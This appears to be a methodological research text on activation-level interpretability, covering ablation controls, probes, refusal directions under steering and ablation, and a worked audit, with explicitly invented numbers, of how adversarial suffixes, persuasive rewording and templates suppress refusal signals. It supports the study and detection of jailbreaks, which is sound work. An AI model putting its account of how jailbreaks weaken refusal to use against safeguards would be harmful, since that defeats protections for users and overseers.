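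Ablation produced a shift of 0.0028, with a 95% interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. This was the largest effect in the study, though only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint. In all three repetitions, it clearly exceeded the effect of ablating random directions with the same covariance as the activations. The size of the edits doesn't explain this difference, since ablating the random directions removed about 1.9 times as much from the activations as ablating the target did.

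But directions fitted to scrambled option labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the target direction's. The decision rule, fixed before the final test, required the control's share to be reliably below 50%, so the target direction failed. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on having the right labels, and a study that used only the covariance-matched control would have missed this.

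Scrambling doesn't isolate the hint perfectly, because the scrambled directions come from the same activation differences as the real ones and may retain part of the target, as in *SteerCheck*. Measuring the cosine between each scrambled direction and the target would show how much this matters. Either way, the experiment doesn't establish whether the explanation uses the hint.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later, passed the rule in one experiment. This experiment replaced the activation's component along the direction with the component from the other hint, instead of ablating the direction. The edits along the target direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled controls and 12 times as large as those along the covariance-matched ones, which could explain why the model passed.

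### Directions that decode a variable without controlling it

A direction can carry almost perfect information about a variable even though intervening on it has no effect on the model's predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrate this in two models. One is a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Because the process is known, they could calculate what the model should predict after any change in its belief about the hidden state. The other is Llama-2-7B, where the variable is the birth year of a named person born between 1900 and 1999. In Llama, they replaced the activation's component along the direction with the component from the activation for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that person's birth decade.

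Researchers fitted linear probes by ordinary regression and ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They compared the resulting directions with one chosen directly for its effect under intervention.

| Model | Probe | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the direction chosen by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Ordinary | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
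| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |

The ordinary probes decode most accurately but are the worst at controlling the output. In Llama, their error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes decode less accurately, but they move the output roughly as they should in the small transformer and about halve the error in Llama. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by intervention error on the same data, which makes the ridge probes look slightly better than they are, but choosing among about a dozen penalties can't plausibly explain the hundredfold gap in the small transformer.

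The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations,

weight = covariance with the variable / (variance along the component + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the variable, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01. Low-variance components can get their small covariances from sampling noise or from real patterns that the model doesn't use.

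Testing on new examples catches the problem only in some cases. In Llama, the ordinary probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. In the small transformer, the ordinary probe still decoded about ten times better than the ridge probe on new sequences, but intervening on it had no effect.

The size of the edit matters here too. The variance along Llama's ordinary probe was 0.021, compared with 3.83 for the ridge probe, so swapping components between people made edits about 13 times smaller along the ordinary probe. A much larger push along the ordinary probe might change the output, but the experiment was designed to test whether the differences that normally occur along the direction affect the model's answer.

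A difference in means avoids this problem. As λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances alone, which for a label with two values are proportional to the difference between the means. But the direction may still not control the output. In Llama, the ridge direction moved towards the one chosen by intervention as λ increased, then away again when λ became too large.

### Eleven refusal directions under steering and ablation

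Joad and colleagues tested their 11 refusal directions on 200 prompts, 100 that the model should refuse and 100 benign ones. They chose the prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. In each model, they added vectors of equal length for all 11 directions. The table shows refusal rates after steering, first for the prompts the model should refuse and then for the benign ones.

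| Direction | Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Unsupported requests (CoCoNot) | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including benign requests. In Gemma, these included the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal, which are nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.06). Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob, because refusals of harmful and benign prompts rise together whichever direction they use.

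The refusal rates are so close to 100% that they can obscure real differences between directions. If one direction needs half as much strength as another to produce refusal, both can still reach 100% at a high enough strength. Comparing directions across the full range of strengths is more informative, and in that comparison the directions for CoCoNot's non-safety categories took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests is a clear exception in Qwen, where refusal rates stayed close to the unsteered 50%.

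The content of the replies differed more across directions than the refusal rates did. Directions for requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals emphasizing that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. A classifier that only labels replies as refusals or answers would miss this difference.

The effects of ablation were much less uniform. Depending on the direction, ablation turned between 1% and 74% of Qwen's refusals of harmful requests into non-refusals, between 14% and 39% of Llama's, and at most 14% of Gemma's. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories turned between 70% and 87% into non-refusals, which supports the idea of a shared component. The paper also reports that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where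 ablating that direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into non-refusals, unless the difference comes from the test prompts.

Directions can steer alike and still differ under ablation for a simple geometric reason. Suppose that refusal depends on the projection on a single direction r, and another direction v has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Steering along v then works as well as steering along r if the vector is about 3.3 times as long. But if the refusal signal in the activation is s × r, ablating v leaves a projection on r of

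s × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.91s

Ablation has no adjustable strength, so it can't compensate for the low cosine. This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, though Joad and colleagues' evidence for several components suggests that a single r is too simple.

### Why cosine and effect can disagree

For a small intervention, the change in a behaviour score is approximately

change ≈ c × (v · g)

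where c is the length of the added vector, v is its direction, and g is the gradient, which points where the score rises fastest. Only the component of v along g matters. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with g but are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine with each other is just 0.09, yet they change the score equally. A low cosine therefore doesn't imply different effects.

The vector against sycophancy in *SteerCheck* has a cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient of the behaviour score. *SteerCheck* also tests directions built to have a chosen cosine with the gradient, with the rest of each direction perpendicular to it. At the same KL divergence, directions with a cosine of 0.20 raised the score by 4.27, slightly more than the original vector's 4.23. If the perpendicular part is random, the expected cosine between these directions and the original vector is only 0.20 × 0.15 =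 0.03.

The formula also shows why a strong effect doesn't identify a unique direction. With 4,096 coordinates, a direction has 4,095 degrees of freedom, and fixing its component along g removes only one. Many directions share that component but can differ in their other effects on the model.

Measured cosines predict effects to some extent. *How Far Can You Steer?* steered one behaviour while measuring another, for every ordered pair of seven behaviours at seven depths in four models. Across these 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine and the effect was 0.29. The p-value was 0.0002, the smallest the test could give, because seven behaviours can be rearranged in only 5,040 ways. The correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect, ignoring signs, was only 0.04. In these models, the cosine weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would raise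 or lower another, but barely predicted by how much.

Similar effects on one measure don't show that two directions are interchangeable. In Llama 3, the harmfulness and refusal directions studied by Zhao and colleagues both made the model refuse harmless requests, but they had opposite effects in the reply-inversion test. To find out whether two directions do the same thing, researchers should compare them on several outcomes, at strengths low enough that neither has reached its maximum effect.

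## A worked test of an adversarial-prompt direction

Adversarial text is text that someone adds to a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. A popular explanation is that this text moves the model's activations opposite to the refusal direction. A strongly negative cosine between the refusal direction and this movement does not by itself show this, because the way researchers calculate the two directions can produce one even if the added text has nothing to do with refusal.

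### The mean that both directions share

Let H be the mean activation on plain harmful prompts, B the mean on harmless prompts, and A the mean on harmful prompts with adversarial text added, all at the same layer and token. The refusal direction r and the adversarial-prompt direction a are

r = H − B

a = A − H

H is added in r and subtracted in a. Anything that sets the plain harmful prompts apart from both other sets therefore makes the cosine more negative. For example, if the plain harmful prompts are short and the other two sets are long, r contains the difference "short minus long" and a contains "long minus short".

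Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, calculated vectors like *a* for several kinds of adversarial prompt. Pairs of these vectors had cosines of about 0.4 to 0.6. Since all the vectors subtract the same mean for plain requests, the calculation in the baselines section predicts a cosine of about 0.5 even if the kinds of prompt have nothing else in common.

They also found that a vector from one kind of adversarial prompt could make other kinds less effective, which they say may indicate a similar internal mechanism. Their control, a random vector, doesn't rule out another explanation. Reversing a gives H − A, which moves activations towards those of plain harmful prompts, which the model refuses. This could restore refusal regardless of how the adversarial text worked. A vector calculated from neutral added text would be a better control, because its reverse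 also points towards H.

### Random displacement or replaced content

If adversarial text moves activations in a direction unrelated to refusal, we expect a cosine near 0, with the spread that baselines from the model's own activations give. But added text can also crowd out the request. The weights that a token's attention gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so attention to the added text leaves less for the request. Suppose that unrelated content with a mean activation of U replaces a share p of what the request contributes. Then

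A = (1 − p)H + pU

a = A − H = p(U − H)

The share p affects the length of a but not its direction. If U, H and B are unrelated and equally far from a common centre, the cosine between a and the refusal direction is about −0.5 whether the text replaces 5% of the request or all of it, so even a paragraph about gardening could give that value.

The value changes if the three means are at different distances from the centre, so researchers should measure the effect of neutral text in their own model rather than assume −0.5.

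Adding the same adversarial text to harmless requests helps show whether the text pushes against refusal or replaces the request's content. If it pushes against refusal, the projection on the refusal direction falls for both harmful and harmless requests. If it replaces the content, the projection falls for harmful requests but rises for harmless ones, so the two groups move closer together.

### Choosing the prompts, texts and token

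The two directions need separate harmful prompts. If they share prompts, the sampling error in H enters them with opposite signs and lowers their cosine. The effect is largest when the added text erases everything specific to each request. Suppose r has a true squared length of 0.70V, as in Varshney's measurements at layer 12, and a has 0.1V. Sharing 32 harmful prompts then lowers the cosine by about 0.1, while sharing 512 lowers it by less than 0.01. Shared data can also inflate a similarity. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that in a speech model, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from using the same speakers for both. Using separate prompts does not remove the effect of the true mean H. To compute a, the researcher should still use the same requests with and without the added text.

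The control texts should have the same number of tokens as the adversarial ones. Neutral text, such as a historical fact, shows what happens when the prompt contains another readable topic. Random text shows the effect of unreadable material, which matters because some adversarial text is also unreadable. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif use both in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), along with formatting instructions such as a request to reply in capitals. These are a useful third control because they tell the model how to reply without asking it to comply.

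One adversarial text isn't enough, however many requests the researcher adds it to. Its topic and wording are the same in every prompt, so averaging over requests doesn't remove their effect from *a*. The researcher should average over several texts and keep others for testing.

The researcher also needs to analyze successful and failed cases separately. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that the activations of successful adversarial prompts moved further towards those of harmless prompts than the activations of failed ones did, most noticeably in Llama models. However, if the model answers whenever the refusal signal is low, the prompts it answers will have a low signal even when the added text had no effect. To avoid this selection effect, the researcher can measure each text's success rate on one set of requests and its effect on activations with a different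 set.

Finally, all prompts need the same specified read-out token, such as the last token of the chat template. The last token of the user's message is a poor choice because it is part of the request in a plain prompt, but part of the adversarial text when that text comes at the end.

### An audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher reads activations with 4,096 coordinates at layer 12, on the last template token. The refusal direction comes from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The adversarial-prompt direction comes from another 256 harmful prompts, with eight adversarial texts added to them. The researcher also adds eight neutral texts of the same lengths to these prompts. The mean activation with the neutral texts is N, and the resulting direction is n = N − H.

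Three vectors span at most three dimensions, so we can choose axes that describe each vector with three numbers. We use the refusal direction as the first axis and choose the scale so that r has length 10.

r = (10, 0, 0)

a = (−4, 8, 0)

n = (−3, 4, 5)

The cosine between a and r is −4 / √80 = −0.45, which is 29 standard deviations from zero on the isotropic baseline. The split-half cosines are 0.98 for r and 0.94 for a, so both directions are reproducible. We also compare r with 999 control directions that have the same covariance as the activations. Their cosines with r have a standard deviation of 0.12, and none is as far from zero as −0.45, so the p-value is 0.001. A researcher who stopped here would report that adversarial text moves activations against refusal.

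But neutral text gives a cosine of −3 / √50 = −0.42. Subtracting n from a removes the shared mean altogether:

a − n = (A − H) − (N − H) = A − N = (−1, 4, −5)

The cosine of this difference with r is −1 / √42 = −0.15. This is still ten standard deviations from zero on the isotropic baseline, but 205 of the 999 covariance-matched directions give cosines at least as far from zero, so the p-value is 0.21. Neutral text accounts for three of the four units by which the adversarial text moved the activations against the refusal direction.

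The average could hide a larger effect from the texts that work, so the researcher uses separate requests to find the four most successful texts. The researcher then adds every text to harmful and harmless requests.

| Added text (all numbers invented) | Projection, harmful requests | Projection, harmless requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Random | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Neutral | 7 | 2 | 5 |
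| Adversarial, all eight | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Adversarial, four that usually work | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Adversarial, four that usually fail | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The texts that usually work lower the projection of harmful requests by 2.5 units more than neutral text does. They also raise the projection of harmless requests, which a push against refusal would not do. The formula for replaced content fits better. Under that formula, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks to 1 − p of its original size, so p is 0.5 for neutral text and 0.8 for the texts that usually work. To match every row, the unrelated content must have a projection between 3 and 4, well inside the range from harmless to harmful.

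This is also why subtracting neutral text is an imperfect correction. If adversarial text displaces more of the request than neutral text does, A − N still has a negative component along H, and the cosine stays negative even if the text has no special connection to refusal. The researcher can check for this by adding the same texts to cooking and sport requests. If the gap between these two kinds of request also shrinks by about 80%, the successful texts displace requests in general.

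The comparison between successful and unsuccessful texts is weaker than it looks from the number of prompts, because the sample is only eight texts. There are 70 ways to divide eight texts into two groups of four, so even a perfect separation has a one-sided p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. The researcher should repeat the comparison on texts that were not used to choose the layer or calculate the direction.

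If the pattern holds there, the result supports a narrower claim than the researcher's original one, namely that successful texts reduce the refusal signal more than neutral text does, probably by crowding out the request. The audit doesn't show whether the lower signal makes the model answer. To test that, the researcher would have to restore the missing component and compare the effect with those of control directions.

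*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports this kind of test for inserted text that has the opposite effect, making models refuse more. Subtracting 1.5 times the average activation shift that the text caused removed between 41% and 92% of the increase in refusals across eight models. Random directions of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points, and random directions matched on KL divergence also had less effect than the measured shift. In one model, the paper also compares harm-worded with neutral-worded text. Subtracting half the shift for the harm-worded text lowered the refusal rate by 8.0 points, and adding it for the neutral-worded text raised the rate by 8.6 points. This is good evidence that the wording matters, not just the presence of extra text.

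### The suffix experiment of Arditi and colleagues

Arditi and colleagues ran an early version of the random-text control in 2024. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix (text added at the end), and with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length. At every layer, they measured the cosine between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, and compared these values with those from 128 harmless requests.

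The cosine was high for plain harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. Making the prompt longer therefore doesn't explain the drop. Random text also had much less effect here than neutral text has in the invented audit.

This experiment measures something different from the cosine between a and r. An adversarial text could remove the entire gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction while moving the activation twice as far at right angles to it. The cosine between a and r would then be only −1 / √5, or about −0.45, even though the refusal signal had disappeared. A much smaller shift with the same proportions would give the same cosine, so researchers should also report the change in projection.

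Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention part) that contributed most to the refusal direction. With a random suffix of the same length as the adversarial one, these heads attended mainly to the request, but with the adversarial suffix, their attention shifted to the suffix. This suggests that the adversarial suffix did crowd out the request.

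The paper notes that its analysis covers only one model and one adversarial suffix. The comparison is also uneven, because every request had the same adversarial suffix but a different random one. Averaging over requests removes most effects specific to any one random suffix but keeps those specific to the adversarial suffix. Comparing against several fixed neutral texts would be fairer.

The refusal signal doesn't always fall as far as it did in Qwen. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured five refusal directions in Llama 3 8B on 200 harmful requests. Their average cosines with the activations were 0.07 to 0.08 for the plain harmful requests and at most 0.03 for harmless ones. Adversarial prompts lowered the cosines by 10% to 58%, depending on the kind of prompt. A 58% drop from 0.075 leaves about 0.03, close to the harmless level, but a 10% drop leaves almost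 the whole signal.

### When the harmfulness signal persists

A weaker refusal signal could mean the model no longer registers the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested this using the similarity scores described in the section on read-out tokens, averaged over all layers. The score at the last token of the user's message measures harmfulness, and the score at the last template token measures refusal.

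The test covered prompts with adversarial suffixes, requests reworded to be persuasive, and requests placed inside a prepared template. With suffixes and templates, the refusal score was generally negative, but the harmfulness score was high in some cases. Some of the persuasive prompts had a negative harmfulness score, so persuasive rewording could make the model represent a request as harmless.

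The harmfulness score also works as a detector. The table gives the share of successful adversarial prompts that still had a positive score, meaning they were closer to the harmful average.

| Model | Suffix | Persuasive rewording | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Most of these prompts made the model answer but left the harmfulness signal in place, although persuasive rewording removed the signal more than half the time in Llama 2. The figures for suffixes need a further check because the last token of the user's message is then part of the suffix, which could itself raise the harmfulness score whatever the request. Scoring harmless requests with the same suffixes would test this.

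Chua and colleagues found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B using different kinds of adversarial prompts. At layer 27, successful prompts that gave the model a persona kept the harmfulness signal but lowered the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code lowered both. Requests reworded to change their apparent meaning lowered the harmfulness signal but still activated the refusal direction.

The reworded requests are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial prompts always work by moving activations against refusal. They also don't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. Rewording changes the request instead of adding text to it, so a claim restricted to added text could still hold. The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to reply, strongly for the persona and reworded prompts and more weakly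 for the code prompts. A low harmfulness score before the reply therefore doesn't mean that the model never registers the harm.

### Other movement and the tokens before the reply

Later studies use many more adversarial texts and support part of the original claim. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that the most successful texts considerably reduced how closely activations matched the refusal direction, while the least successful ones barely changed it. Movement away from the refusal direction was the strongest predictor of success in most of the models they tested.

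Movement at right angles to the refusal direction generally correlated less strongly with success. After controlling for the other factors, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is another reason to report the projection, because the cosine between a and r moves closer to zero whenever an adversarial text causes more of this other movement, whether or not that movement affects the reply. These are correlations across texts and requests, so they don't establish which movement causes the model to answer.

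Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect of adversarial suffixes mainly to the template tokens just before the reply. With successful suffixes, these tokens drew much more on the suffix and much less on the request than they did with random text, neutral text or formatting instructions. This fits the replaced-content explanation, but it also means the amount replaced depends on the text. A control with neutral text of equal length may therefore underestimate how much of a negative cosine comes from displacing the request.
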